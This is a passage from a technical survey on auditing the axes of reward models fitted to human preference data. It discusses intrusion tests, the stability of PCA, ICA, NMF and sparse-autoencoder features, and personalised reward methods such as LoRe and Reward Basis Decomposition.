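Hoyle and colleagues tested whether NPMI, an automated measure of topic coherence, still agreed with human judgments. They fitted LDA and two neural models to Wikipedia and New York Times articles, with 50 topics per model. At least 15 people judged each topic, either by picking out a word that didn't belong or by rating how related the words were on a three-point scale. D-VAE, one of the neural models, scored clearly highest on NPMI. People were somewhat better at finding the word that didn't belong in D-VAE's topics, but they rated LDA's topics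 higher.

Across individual topics, automated scores correlated with human judgments at 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the score, the test and the text used to count words. Hoyle and colleagues also simulated comparisons between models by drawing random sets of topics. When NPMI differed significantly between two sets, people saw no such difference in 31 to 48% of cases. With the best alternative score, this still happened in about one in five cases.

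These four topics from the New York Times show how the measures can disagree:

| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, officials, county, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

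NPMI gives high scores to specialised words that nearly always appear together, such as the abbreviations in company earnings reports, and low scores to words that are related in meaning but don't often occur within ten words of each other. People can also fail to recognise a coherent topic. The "bedroom" topic comes from property listings and makes sense to anyone who knows that the newspaper prints them, but people did little better than guessing on its intrusion test. An axis that fails an intrusion test may therefore still measure something real that the people taking the test don't recognise.

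The disagreement persists with newer models and expert judges. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, 2026) applied six methods, including LDA and NMF, to 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. Five philosophy students then tried to spot the one intruder among five words. Top2Vec, an embedding method, had the highest coherence scores, but the students found the smallest share of its intruders, 69%. They found the largest share, 90%, for BERTopic, another embedding method, which had the second-lowest coherence scores. NMF was in between on both measures. Prouteau and colleagues caution that the margins of error were large.

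### Language models as judges

Recent work has measured how well language models' answers agree with people's on the same tests. The most thorough comparison is by Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*. They argue that a list of top words gives an incomplete view of a topic, so their test follows how social scientists use topics. A person and a language model each read seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic, write a label for it, and then rate how well seven other documents fit the label.

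Hoyle and colleagues then measured how often a language model's ratings were at least as close to the other people's ratings as a randomly chosen person's were. The larger models met this standard 52 to 57% of the time on Wikipedia articles and 61 to 67% on summaries of US congressional bills. One small model's figures were only 22% and 30%. The larger models could therefore replace one human judge, but not a whole panel, whose disagreements are a sign of a poor topic. NPMI barely correlated with people's ranking of the topics.

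Agreement is less reliable in other settings. Karakkaparambil James (2026), in *When Lexical Change Misleads*, had GPT-5.5 and three people judge whether 120 topics kept their meaning as their vocabulary changed over the years. The overall correlation between GPT-5.5 and the people was 0.48, but it ranged from −0.19 to 0.72 depending on the topic model and the collection. Some of that range is due to chance, because each combination of model and collection had only 20 topics.

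*Similar but Not Redundant* (2026) compares language-model judges with NPMI on three collections. On two, the language model found intruders more often in topics with higher NPMI, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.67. On the third, the correlation was −0.08. Researchers should therefore check a language-model judge against human judgments on a sample of their own data.

### Anchor words and anchor comparisons

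The intrusion tests measure whether people can read a topic, but not whether other topics could also explain the data. Arora and colleagues proved that a program can recover the true topics if each one has an anchor word, a word that occurs with reasonable probability in that topic and never in any other. For example, "soccer" might be an anchor word for sport. Sports articles don't have to contain it, but any article that does must be partly about sport.

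In the example with three articles, "goal" is an anchor word for sport and "vote" is one for politics. "Goal" occurs 1, 0 and 1 times across the articles, which matches the amount of sport in each. "Vote" occurs 0, 1 and 1 times, and "win" occurs 1, 1 and 2 times. The counts for "win" are the sum of the counts for "goal" and "vote", so "win" belongs equally to both topics. Once we know the anchor words, we can work out every other word's loadings in the same way.

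A program can also find the anchor words by itself. After rescaling, every word's pattern of use is a weighted average of the anchor words' patterns. If we plot each word as a point, the anchor words are the corners of the shape that the points form. Real documents are too short for this to work directly, so Arora and colleagues' method counts how often words occur together across the whole collection. The method allows correlated topics, unlike ICA.

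The number of documents needed for the guarantee grows with the sixth power of the number of topics and the sixth power of 1/p, where p is the anchor word's probability within its topic. Halving p can therefore require 64 times as many documents. *Testing Hypotheses of Covariate Effects on Topics of Discourse* (2025) points out that real text never fits the model exactly.

The counterpart in preference data is an **anchor comparison**, a pair of responses that tests a single taste. In the toy example, pair 1 tests only brevity and pair 2 tests only warmth. Anchor comparisons resolve the ambiguity NMF left in the crowd of 95 people like C and five like A, where the second axis could be warmth or C's whole profile. If it were C's profile, no pair would test brevity alone, because pairs 1 and 3 would load on both axes. Requiring an anchor comparison for every axis therefore leaves only brevity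 and warmth.

Researchers could write anchor comparisons themselves, for example by making one response warmer and changing nothing else. They would then know in advance what each axis means, and they could measure dislikes as well as likes. Annotator D's log-odds of 2 on pair 1 and −2 on pair 2 show a liking for brevity and a dislike of warmth. Dislikes make it harder to search for unknown anchor comparisons, because with negative weights the anchors no longer have to be at the corners.

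Arora and colleagues' method recovers topics even when each document is too short to estimate its mixture of topics. By analogy, judgments from many annotators, each covering a few pairs, might be enough to determine the axes, though not any one person's weights. The annotators would need to judge overlapping sets of pairs, because the method depends on words that occur in the same documents. The proof covers word counts, not choices, so it doesn't guarantee that this would work on preference data.

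It is hard to change only one quality of a response. A warmer answer is often longer, and a more cautious one often contains less advice. With written comparisons, researchers also find only the tastes they think to test.

### An intrusion test for reward axes

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted word intrusion to the features of sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model. Each question showed five passages, and the task was to pick the one that didn't activate a given feature. Paulo and Belrose answered the questions themselves for 56 features and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Scores from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a correlation of 0.85 with theirs. The test doesn't use written descriptions of the features, so a poor description can't lower the score of an interpretable feature.

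The same design would work for a reward axis:

1. Choose four comparisons with similar loadings on the axis, and place the response with more of the quality on the left.
2. Add an intruder, a comparison with a loading near zero on this axis but a high loading on another.
3. Shuffle the five comparisons and ask which one doesn't differ from left to right in the same way as the others.
4. Repeat with new comparisons and new people, and record how often they find the intruder.

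For a warmth axis, the left-hand response might be warmer in four comparisons, about a recipe, a tax form, a marathon and a lost passport. In the fifth comparison, the intruder, the prompt might be about a broken printer and the left-hand response might be longer but no warmer. All five prompts should cover different subjects so that people can't find the intruder by its subject. The intruder should also be about equally similar to the other comparisons for every axis tested. Prouteau and colleagues found that people did slightly worse when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic's words, so uneven similarity can make one method look better than another.

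The comparisons should come from the whole range of loadings. Paulo and Belrose were right 78% of the time on the passages that activated a feature most strongly, compared with an average of 65% overall. A test that used only the strongest examples could also pass a mixed axis. In the comparisons that score highest on "brevity plus warmth", the left-hand response is both shorter and warmer, so people might notice the warmth and find the intruder. Further down the range, the left-hand response may be only shorter or only warmer, so the comparisons no longer share one quality.

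*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar test with at least 24 questions per feature and counts a feature as interpretable if the judge finds half the intruders. Someone guessing on 24 questions would find half the intruders less than once in 1,000 attempts. Testing 32 reward axes this way would take 768 questions, or about 77 people answering ten each. The responses would have to be short, because each question involves reading ten of them. People can also find intruders among texts longer than single words. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), annotators looked for one intruder among six short summaries, mostly of conversations with chatbots, and found it 93 to 98% of the time.

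The intruder test should include random directions and principal components, to show how often people find the intruder when an axis was not chosen to be interpretable. The test would not detect two axes that measure the same thing, such as the separate refusal features in the LM Arena data. Prouteau and colleagues test for this problem in topic models by showing people eight words and asking whether they come from one topic or two. Researchers could do the same with comparisons from two reward axes.

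No published study appears to have run an intrusion test on preference data. The three researchers who rated features for Movva and colleagues judged whether each written description was clear. *RewardExplainer* has a language model read an explanation of a reward and pick the response that fits it better, then checks whether the reward model scores that response higher. Both studies tested written descriptions, not whether people could recognise an axis from examples.

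A good first intrusion test would use the sparse features that Movva and colleagues published. Language models described these features more accurately than principal components from the same data, and the test would show whether people also recognise the sparse features more easily.

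## Whether the same axes return from new data or a new start

An axis may be easy to recognise even if it appears in only one fit. If the axes change whenever a developer collects more judgments or reruns the program, someone has to name them all again, and an audit of the old axes no longer applies.

Axes can change for three reasons, and measuring the effect of one means holding the other two fixed.

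- The sample is new. To test this, split the annotators at random into two halves and fit each half separately. Splitting the judgments instead would put the same people in both halves.
- The program starts from different random values, as many programs do, including Shenfeld and colleagues' PReF. To test this, refit the same table from several starts.
- The number of axes is different. To test this, refit the same table with, say, 16 axes and then 32.

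### Matching axes and comparing subspaces

The Hungarian algorithm matches the axes of two fits by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. A quicker method pairs each axis with its nearest neighbour in the other fit, but can give several axes the same match. PCA and ICA leave the signs of their axes arbitrary, so for them we use the absolute value of the cosine.

An average cosine of 0.8 can mean that every axis moved a little, or that most stayed the same and a few disappeared. Many studies therefore count the share of axes whose match has a cosine of at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees. This standard is strict in a space with hundreds of dimensions but useless in a plane, where two perpendicular axes always pass because each is within 45 degrees of its best match in any other perpendicular pair.

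We can also compare the subspaces that the two fits span by computing how much of each axis's squared length lies within the other fit's subspace. In the toy example, the best pairing of brevity and warmth with the two SVD axes has cosines of 0.87 and 0.50. But the squares of brevity's cosines with the two SVD axes, 0.75 and 0.25, sum to 1, so brevity lies entirely in their plane, as does warmth. A subspace can therefore stay the same while the axes inside it change. A person's complete reward direction can also be stable in this way, which is what Eldagla and colleagues report.

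### Eigenvalue gaps in PCA

PCA with an exact solver has no random start, and computing more components leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Only new data can move its axes, and how far they move depends on the gaps between eigenvalues.

Suppose the variances along two components are 1.00 and 0.95. In a new sample, the two will be slightly correlated by chance, which puts a small number e off the diagonal of the covariance matrix:

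[1.00 e; e 0.95]

The new components are at an angle θ to the old ones, where

tan 2θ = 2e / (difference between the eigenvalues)

If e is 0.05, tan 2θ = 0.10 / 0.05 = 2, and the axes turn by about 32 degrees. If the second eigenvalue is 0.50 instead, tan 2θ = 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2, and they turn by only about 6 degrees. In both cases the axes still span the same plane.

For roughly Gaussian data with n rows, e is typically about √(1.00 × 0.95 / n). An error of this size would turn the two close components by about 23 degrees with the 1,500 annotators in PRISM, and by 1.5 degrees with the 550,000 pairs that Luo and colleagues used. But later components often have much closer eigenvalues, and if two differ by only 0.1%, even 550,000 pairs could leave them about 35 degrees off. An auditor should check the gap on either side of a component before naming it. If the gap is small, it is safer to treat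 the neighbouring components as a group.

### Icasso

The components ICA finds depend on both the sample and the starting point. Himberg and Hyvärinen (2003) explain in *ICASSO* that a finite sample causes statistical errors and that the function ICA optimises may have many local optima. Their program, usually written Icasso, measures how reliably each component returns.

1. Run ICA many times, using a new random start, a resampled table, or both.
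2. Compute the absolute correlation between every two components from all the runs.
3. Sort the components into as many clusters as there are axes, so that similar components end up together.
4. Score each cluster by the average similarity among its members, minus their average similarity to components outside it.

If the members' average similarity is 0.95 and their similarity to outsiders is 0.10, the score is 0.85. A score of 1 means every run returned the same component. *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder*, a brain-imaging study, uses 20 runs and cites a threshold of 0.8 from earlier work. It also repeats the analysis with 2, 4, 6 and 9 components to see which ones still appear when the number changes.

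The choice in step 1 determines what the score means. If two tastes are Gaussian, no rotation is correct, but chance irregularities in one sample may still favour a particular rotation. New starts on that sample could then return the same meaningless axes every time, and only resampling would expose them. *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome* draws 1,084 times with replacement from its 1,084 participants in each run, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. We could resample annotators in the same way. A resample contains about 63% of the people on average, and any two resamples overlap, so the score will probably be higher than for two separate groups.

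Cluster size also helps show whether a component recurs across runs. If each of 30 runs finds a component once, its cluster has 30 members. *Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* reports that Infomax always passed this check on two sets of brain scans, while FastICA sometimes failed it. Icasso itself may need repeating. *Data‐driven MEG analysis to extract fMRI resting‐state networks* describes four repetitions in which the best match to a known brain network varied so much that choosing one seemed arbitrary.

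### Ensembles for NMF

In *Stability of Topic Modeling via Matrix Factorization*, Belford, Mac Namee and Greene (2017) measured how much NMF's topics depend on its starting values. They ran NMF from 100 random starts on each of ten text collections, with between 4 and 20 topics. For every two runs, they matched the topics and compared the top ten words of each matched pair. Their score is the number of words the two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. Two lists that share eight words score 8/12, or 0.67.

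NMF's average scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.88, so two runs typically shared about eight or nine words out of ten. LDA's ranged from 0.53 to 0.86. Even when the word lists are this similar, the documents assigned to each topic can differ greatly between runs. On one collection of New York Times articles, every article kept the same main topic in only 0.4% of pairs of NMF runs.

Belford and colleagues' remedy is an ensemble that applies NMF twice. They first fit 100 NMF models, then stack all the resulting topics into a table with one row per topic and factor that table into the final topics. In the better version, each model leaves out a tenth of the documents and starts from values based on an SVD instead of random ones. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times to measure its stability.

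| Method | Lowest score on any collection | Highest score | Score on newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF, random starts | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| NMF, SVD-based start | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Ensemble, random starts | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble, SVD-based starts and omitted documents | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The ensembles' topics were also slightly more coherent than those from single runs. However, a single fit with an SVD-based start scored 1.00 on eight of the ten collections with about a hundredth of the computation. The ensemble helped most on the noisier newsgroup posts and tweets, which are probably more like preference data.

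These scores come from refitting the same collection, so they do not show whether new documents would give the same topics. For preference data, we could split the annotators in half, build an ensemble from each half, and compare the two. We would also have to choose the number of axes first, because fitting NMF with more axes can replace the old ones instead of adding to them. In the toy example, fitting two axes instead of one replaces "brevity plus warmth" with separate axes for brevity and warmth.

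### How many features two autoencoders share

Most evidence on sparse autoencoders comes from large dictionaries trained on language models' internal activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on identical data in the same order and changed only the random start. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched the same feature in the other run, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of them. Two with about 33,000 features, trained on the smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

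Shared features were easier to describe on average, but some unshared ones also had accurate labels. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the most similar feature in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10. An auditor who trained a single autoencoder could miss a clear pattern that would have appeared in another run.

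Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that much better agreement is possible. Three of their autoencoders on Pythia 160M had an average matched cosine of about 0.80. This is compatible with the 42%, which is a share above a threshold rather than an average. Song and colleagues also used half as many features and chose the training settings that gave the most agreement. The rarest features had an average cosine of 0.51, and the most common ones 0.96. An axis for a rare problem, such as responses that encourage self-harm, may therefore be among the least likely to return.

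The number of features active at once also affects how many return. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders at each of several settings on Pythia 70M. With 64 active features, 64% of the features in one run returned in both of the others. With 256, only 3.4% did. Using information from a single run, their classifier could tell a stable feature from an unstable one in 87% of pairs. The best single predictor was whether a feature had close neighbours in its own dictionary. Features with close neighbours returned more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

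Movva and colleagues' autoencoders for preference data have only 32 features, with an average of four active. Their small size is encouraging because Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agreed more. But they also found that longer training helped, and preference datasets are far smaller than the text collections in these studies.

### Changing the number of features

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough autoencoder would find a canonical set of features, as some researchers had hoped. Such a set would be unique and complete, and its features could not be divided further. They moved features between autoencoders of different sizes. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 had no close match in an autoencoder half its size. Adding such features to the smaller one tended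 to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information.

However, many features in the larger dictionaries were combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues showed this by training one autoencoder on the roughly 49,000 features of another. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, space and words beginning with a capital E. The simpler features explained about 55% of the variation in the original ones.

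Sparsity encourages these combinations. If a response can be short, medium or long and warm, neutral or cold, six features can describe it with two active at a time, while nine combined features, such as "short and warm", need only one active. Increasing the number of features may give a developer an axis for short, warm answers instead of separate controls for length and warmth. Leask and colleagues conclude that autoencoders can still be useful and that the right size depends on the task.

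### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 from different starts. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a match. About 52% of features had a match in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% of them had a match in at most 5%.

The unstable features mostly tracked fragments of words, punctuation and other surface patterns. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable features, even when four times as many were removed. But together the unstable features spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data, in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from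 every start, but the features they found in the plane returned only about a quarter of the time. This is a small-scale case of the rotation ambiguity, because each run described the same plane with different axes.

Unstable features can still be useful. When Gerasimov and colleagues started an autoencoder from highly stable features and trained it further, some features moved towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. Deleting every unstable axis from a reward could likewise remove information. A developer could keep the whole subspace for prediction and name only the axes that return.

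Stability also depends on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. The table shows Gerasimov and colleagues' results for three types of autoencoder with similar numbers of active features. JumpReLU sets activations to zero if they fall below a learned threshold.

| Type of autoencoder | Active features | Variation explained | Features that almost always return | Features that almost never return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
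| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| K largest activations | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found the ReLU type of autoencoder more stable, but Song and colleagues found it less stable. The results may differ because the studies' autoencoders had different numbers of features that never became active.

### Attempts to stabilise autoencoders

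In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to stabilise autoencoders by requiring each feature to be close to a weighted average of real data points. They tested this on the vision model DINOv2, alongside two variants of NMF that accept negative data. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched features from different runs.

| Method | Stability | Variation explained |
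|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Autoencoder, ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Autoencoder, K largest activations | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% |

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that the archetypal autoencoder's dictionary started from the same values in every run, so the runs agreed perfectly before training began. This autoencoder had seemed to combine the stability of NMF with the accuracy of an ordinary autoencoder. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary autoencoder the same shared start and measured the average distance between matched features in two runs, where 0 means identical.

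| Autoencoder | Distance, image data | Distance, text data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random starts | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The shared start explains the stability, and the archetypal constraint made the runs agree less. When archetypal and ordinary autoencoders both began from random starts, the ordinary ones also converged faster. Brzozowski and Chung tested only one class of images and one layer of one language model, so the constraint might help elsewhere. They propose plotting the distance between runs throughout training, which should start high and fall if the data determine the features.

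They also warn that cosines can exaggerate stability if the data are not centred, because all the axes then lean toward the average. This may have raised the stability scores of the NMF variants in Fel and colleagues' comparison. The published figures imply that 15 to 19% of the squared length of the NMF axes lay along one common direction, compared with less than 1% for the autoencoder that keeps the K largest activations.

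Gerasimov and colleagues' remedy resembles an NMF ensemble. They pooled the features of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that recurred most often, and briefly trained a new autoencoder starting from those features. The new autoencoder was more stable than a standard one and explained nearly as much variation, but it required training several autoencoders first. *Aligned Training* (2026) needs only one run. It ties each feature's encoder weights to its decoder weights, which gives separate runs fewer ways to differ, and it reports closer agreement between runs on Gemma 2 2B.

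### What each family repeats, and at what cost

| Family | New start | New sample | Different number of axes | Cost of reliable axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Same axes | Same axes if the eigenvalue gaps are large | Earlier axes stay the same | Little computation, but the axes are often mixtures |
| ICA | Axes can change | Depends on sample size and how non-Gaussian the tastes are | Any axis can change | Dozens of refits, and some components discarded |
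| NMF | Moderate agreement, close to perfect with ensembles | Needs a separate test | Any axis can change | Up to 100 fits, and often a less accurate reconstruction |
| Sparse autoencoder | From 3% to over 80% of features return, depending on type and settings | Needs a separate test | Features split, combine or appear for the first time | Less accurate reconstruction, or several runs to pool |

For preference data, the number of annotators will often be the main limit, because refitting a table with 32 axes 100 times is much easier than finding another 1,500 people. Many of the autoencoder studies even kept the order of the training data fixed, so their results are little help in predicting what a new group of annotators would change.

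### Repeated artefacts

An axis can return every time and still be wrong. In the uncentred toy example, the eigenvalues are 36 and 4, so a disturbance of 2 would turn the SVD axes by less than 4 degrees. The "brevity against warmth" axis would therefore return from almost any similar sample, although no annotator thinks in those terms. ICA would just as consistently mix caution with formality if the two tastes were correlated. Belford and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which a program that always starts from the same arbitrary numbers may always reach the same poor solution.

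Fel and colleagues' other experiments also show that a stable method can be inaccurate. They made collages of four objects, such as gems, and tested whether a single component could detect each object. Convex NMF, the most stable method in their comparison, had the lowest accuracy on DINOv2, at 76.5%. PCA reached 79.8%, ICA 80.9%, semi-NMF 83.0% and the archetypal autoencoder 94.5%. Most of these scores are unimpressive, because always answering "absent" would be right between 56 and 80% of the time, depending on the collection. The archetypal autoencoder did better, so its constraint may be useful even though it doesn't explain the stability.

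Two runs can also disagree when both recover the true features well. Song and colleagues created data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with space for 160. The autoencoders recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77. Because they had twice as many features as necessary, the runs learned different near-copies of the true features and filled the remaining spaces differently.

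Low stability is still a useful warning because it can reveal errors that feature descriptions don't. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on an untrained version of GPT-2 with random weights. Language models could write convincing descriptions of many features, but few of the features returned when the autoencoders were retrained from a new start. Shuffling the preference labels, as suggested earlier for PCA, would be a similar check for reward axes.

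An artefact may reappear even with new annotators if they judge responses from the same source. Suppose one language model wrote every response and ended its warm answers with a question. An axis that combines warmth with closing questions would then appear in every split of the data. To separate the two, researchers would need responses from other models, or pairs in which they had added or removed the closing question.

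## Whether annotators' disagreements can be recovered as axes

A model fitted to new samples of annotators can recover an axis they all value equally just as reliably as one that divides them. So to show that a model has recovered a disagreement, researchers have to give each person separate weights and check that those weights improve predictions of held-out choices. A recent attempt on PRISM and Community Alignment found no such improvement. But on the social network X, a similar factorization of people's ratings recovers a political axis that predicts new ratings well.

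### Personal rewards as mixtures

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, take an existing reward model and replace its single score with several, one for each shared axis. Each person's reward is a weighted average of these scores:

rᵢ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵢₖRₖ(x, y), where every weight wᵢₖ is at least 0 and each person's weights sum to 1

In the experiments, each score Rₖ is a linear function of the response's embedding. Training fits the scores and everyone's weights together, using the Bradley-Terry model. For a new person, the program keeps the scores fixed and fits only the weights, so a few examples may be enough.

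LoRe requires each person's weights to sum to one, which limits the preferences it can represent. Suppose the shared scores are brevity and warmth from the toy example. Annotator C values both fully, but LoRe can only give C weights such as ½ and ½. This halves the strength of both preferences and lowers C's predicted chance of choosing the shorter response in pair 1 from 88% to 73%. Describing A, B and C exactly takes three axes, although their table has rank two. Annotator D, who dislikes warmth, needs an axis that rewards coldness. With a single axis, everyone's weight is 1 and LoRe becomes an ordinary reward model.

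Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of held-out choices on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model trained on everyone's choices. It did equally well on people new to the model, although it had fewer than four examples from each of them on average. The gain was smaller on summaries of Reddit posts, from 63.7% to 66.5%, where the model trained on up to 150 of the roughly 4,000 pairs each annotator had labelled.

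### Separating shared and personal taste

A person's weights in LoRe mix what everyone likes with what only that person likes. Eldagla and colleagues built Reward Basis Decomposition to separate the two. It allows negative weights and splits them into two parts:

rᵤ(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀV(w̄ + δᵤ)

Here e(x, y) is the response's embedding and the columns of V are the axes. The population part, w̄, is the same for everyone, and the personal part, δᵤ, is the difference between person u's weights and w̄. The average weights of annotators A, B, C and D are ¾ on brevity and ¼ on warmth. If we take that average as the population part, then D, whose weights are 1 and −1, has a personal part of ¼ on brevity and −1¼ on warmth.

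Only the sum of the two parts affects predictions, so we could move any amount from the population part into everyone's personal part without changing any reward. Training uses a separate penalty on each part to determine the split. In the tuned version, the penalty on the personal parts is 1,000 times larger, which keeps them small and puts the population part close to the average person.

The split lets us measure what the personal parts contribute. We set them all to zero, so that each person gets the population's reward, and see how much accuracy falls.

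### No gain on real preferences

Eldagla and colleagues took 200 people from the Community Alignment dataset who had each judged at least 50 pairs in English, with a median of 225. They embedded the responses with the Skywork reward model and held back a fifth of the conversation turns for testing. Skywork's own score predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices, Reward Basis Decomposition about 67%, and LoRe 61%. LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training choices, so it had mostly memorised them.

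The whole gain from Reward Basis Decomposition came from the population part. The personal parts contributed −0.0007 ± 0.0019 to held-out accuracy, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither removing the penalty on the personal parts nor restricting the test to the 141 people with at least 200 pairs made a difference.

The researchers also tried adapting the model to 60 new people. The population's reward predicted 66.6% of these people's choices. Accuracy was 65.4% when personal parts were fitted to five pairs from each person, and 66.1% with 50 pairs.

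The results on PRISM were similar. On both datasets, a reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a reward fitted to someone else.

This is a problem for proposals that rely on such models to represent different people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a system in which many personal reward models act as a jury. Each ranks a set of possible answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. To keep up with changing values, developers would recruit new people and fit only their weights. Freedman demonstrated this method on simulated people from different centuries. If the personal parts carry no information, all the jurors will rank the answers in nearly the same way, and the choice of voting rule will make little difference.

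The population's reward reflects people's choices. When Eldagla and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs and refitted the model, accuracy fell to chance. PCA on embedding differences would give almost the same axes after this swap.

They also split 941 people into two halves and fitted a population reward to each. The two reward directions had a cosine of only 0.37, but their scores for held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, and they predicted choices about equally well. This may be because the directions differ mainly in parts of the embedding space where responses hardly vary. An auditor who looked only at the cosine would wrongly conclude that the two halves had different preferences.

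### Planted tastes

When a method finds no personal tastes, it may be unable to detect them, so Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial people, each of whom liked a few qualities and disliked a few others. At least two of these people disagreed about which response was better on 37% of the response pairs.

In one run, a single reward shared by everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while personal rewards predicted 91%. On average, a person's own reward was 40 percentage points more accurate at predicting their choices than another person's reward.

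The artificial people also show why negative weights matter. The table gives accuracy for models with one and two axes.

| Method | One axis | Two axes |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 51% | 89% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | 89% | Not needed for the comparison |

With one axis, LoRe gives everyone the same reward, so it can't represent two people with opposite tastes. It can if it has a second axis, by using one for a quality and the other for its opposite. One signed axis was enough for 89% accuracy, so most of the planted disagreement must have been along a single dimension. Real tastes may be more varied. Even with these planted tastes, Reward Basis Decomposition matched only about half of the people to their own.

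The researchers also planted a preference in PRISM itself. They chose a direction in the embedding space, removed any existing preference along it, and added one that was positive for half the people and negative for the other half. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But even the weakest preference they planted was half as long as a typical embedding difference. If such a difference were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, its component along any one direction would typically be 1/64 of its length, so the planted preference was about 32 times as large. Embedding differences are not spread evenly, so a real preference could be stronger than this comparison suggests, but it could still be far weaker than the planted one.

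Both tests used tastes constructed as directions in the embedding space, so they show that the method can find such directions, but not that the embeddings contain the qualities real people disagree about. Eldagla and colleagues similarly caution that their result covers two datasets and one reward model, and does not rule out weaker preferences or preferences encoded in another way. Other work on Community Alignment did find a small gain from personalizing a single feature, the choice between paragraphs and lists.

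### A formatting error that looked like a preference

While preparing the comparison, Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the code LoRe's developers released. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected response as a list, so the text given to the reward model had brackets, quotation marks and commas around the rejected responses. A model could therefore identify the rejected response from the punctuation alone.

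LoRe predicted about 98% of held-out choices with this error and about 59% once it was corrected, which was no better than the reward model it started from. The error had made all the axes collapse onto the direction that detected the brackets. According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers confirmed in private correspondence that the error had affected their published accuracies. The published accuracy for PRISM was 71.0%, so it is unclear how much the error changed the original results.

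Testing on held-out data could not reveal the error because the held-out responses had the same brackets. Refitting the model would not have revealed it either, since any sample of annotators would have produced the same axis. The model's 98% accuracy in predicting human choices should have been a warning, because in a study mentioned earlier, people who repeated comparisons after three days chose the same side only 68% of the time.

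A direct check is to put the same response on both sides of a pair and run it through the whole program. The two embeddings should be identical, so any difference between them comes from the processing.

### Labels that depend on who wrote the examples

The researchers also warn about concept vectors, which are often used to name axes. To make one for "confidence", a researcher has a language model write pairs of responses that differ in confidence, then subtracts the average embedding of the unconfident responses from that of the confident ones. The researcher labels an axis "confidence" if it points in nearly the same direction as this vector.

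Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical instructions and compared the resulting vectors.

| Concept | Cosine between the two models' vectors |
|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.25 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Creativity | 0.95 |

Having too few examples doesn't explain the differences. When the researchers split one model's examples in half and made a vector from each half, the cosines between the two vectors were 0.85 to 0.99. An auditor could report that a reward favours or penalises "repetition" depending on which model wrote the examples.

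Concepts with different names can also have nearly the same direction. The vectors for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98, and all 11 concepts together had about as much variety as three or four independent ones. An axis that matches "safety" would therefore match "values" almost equally well.

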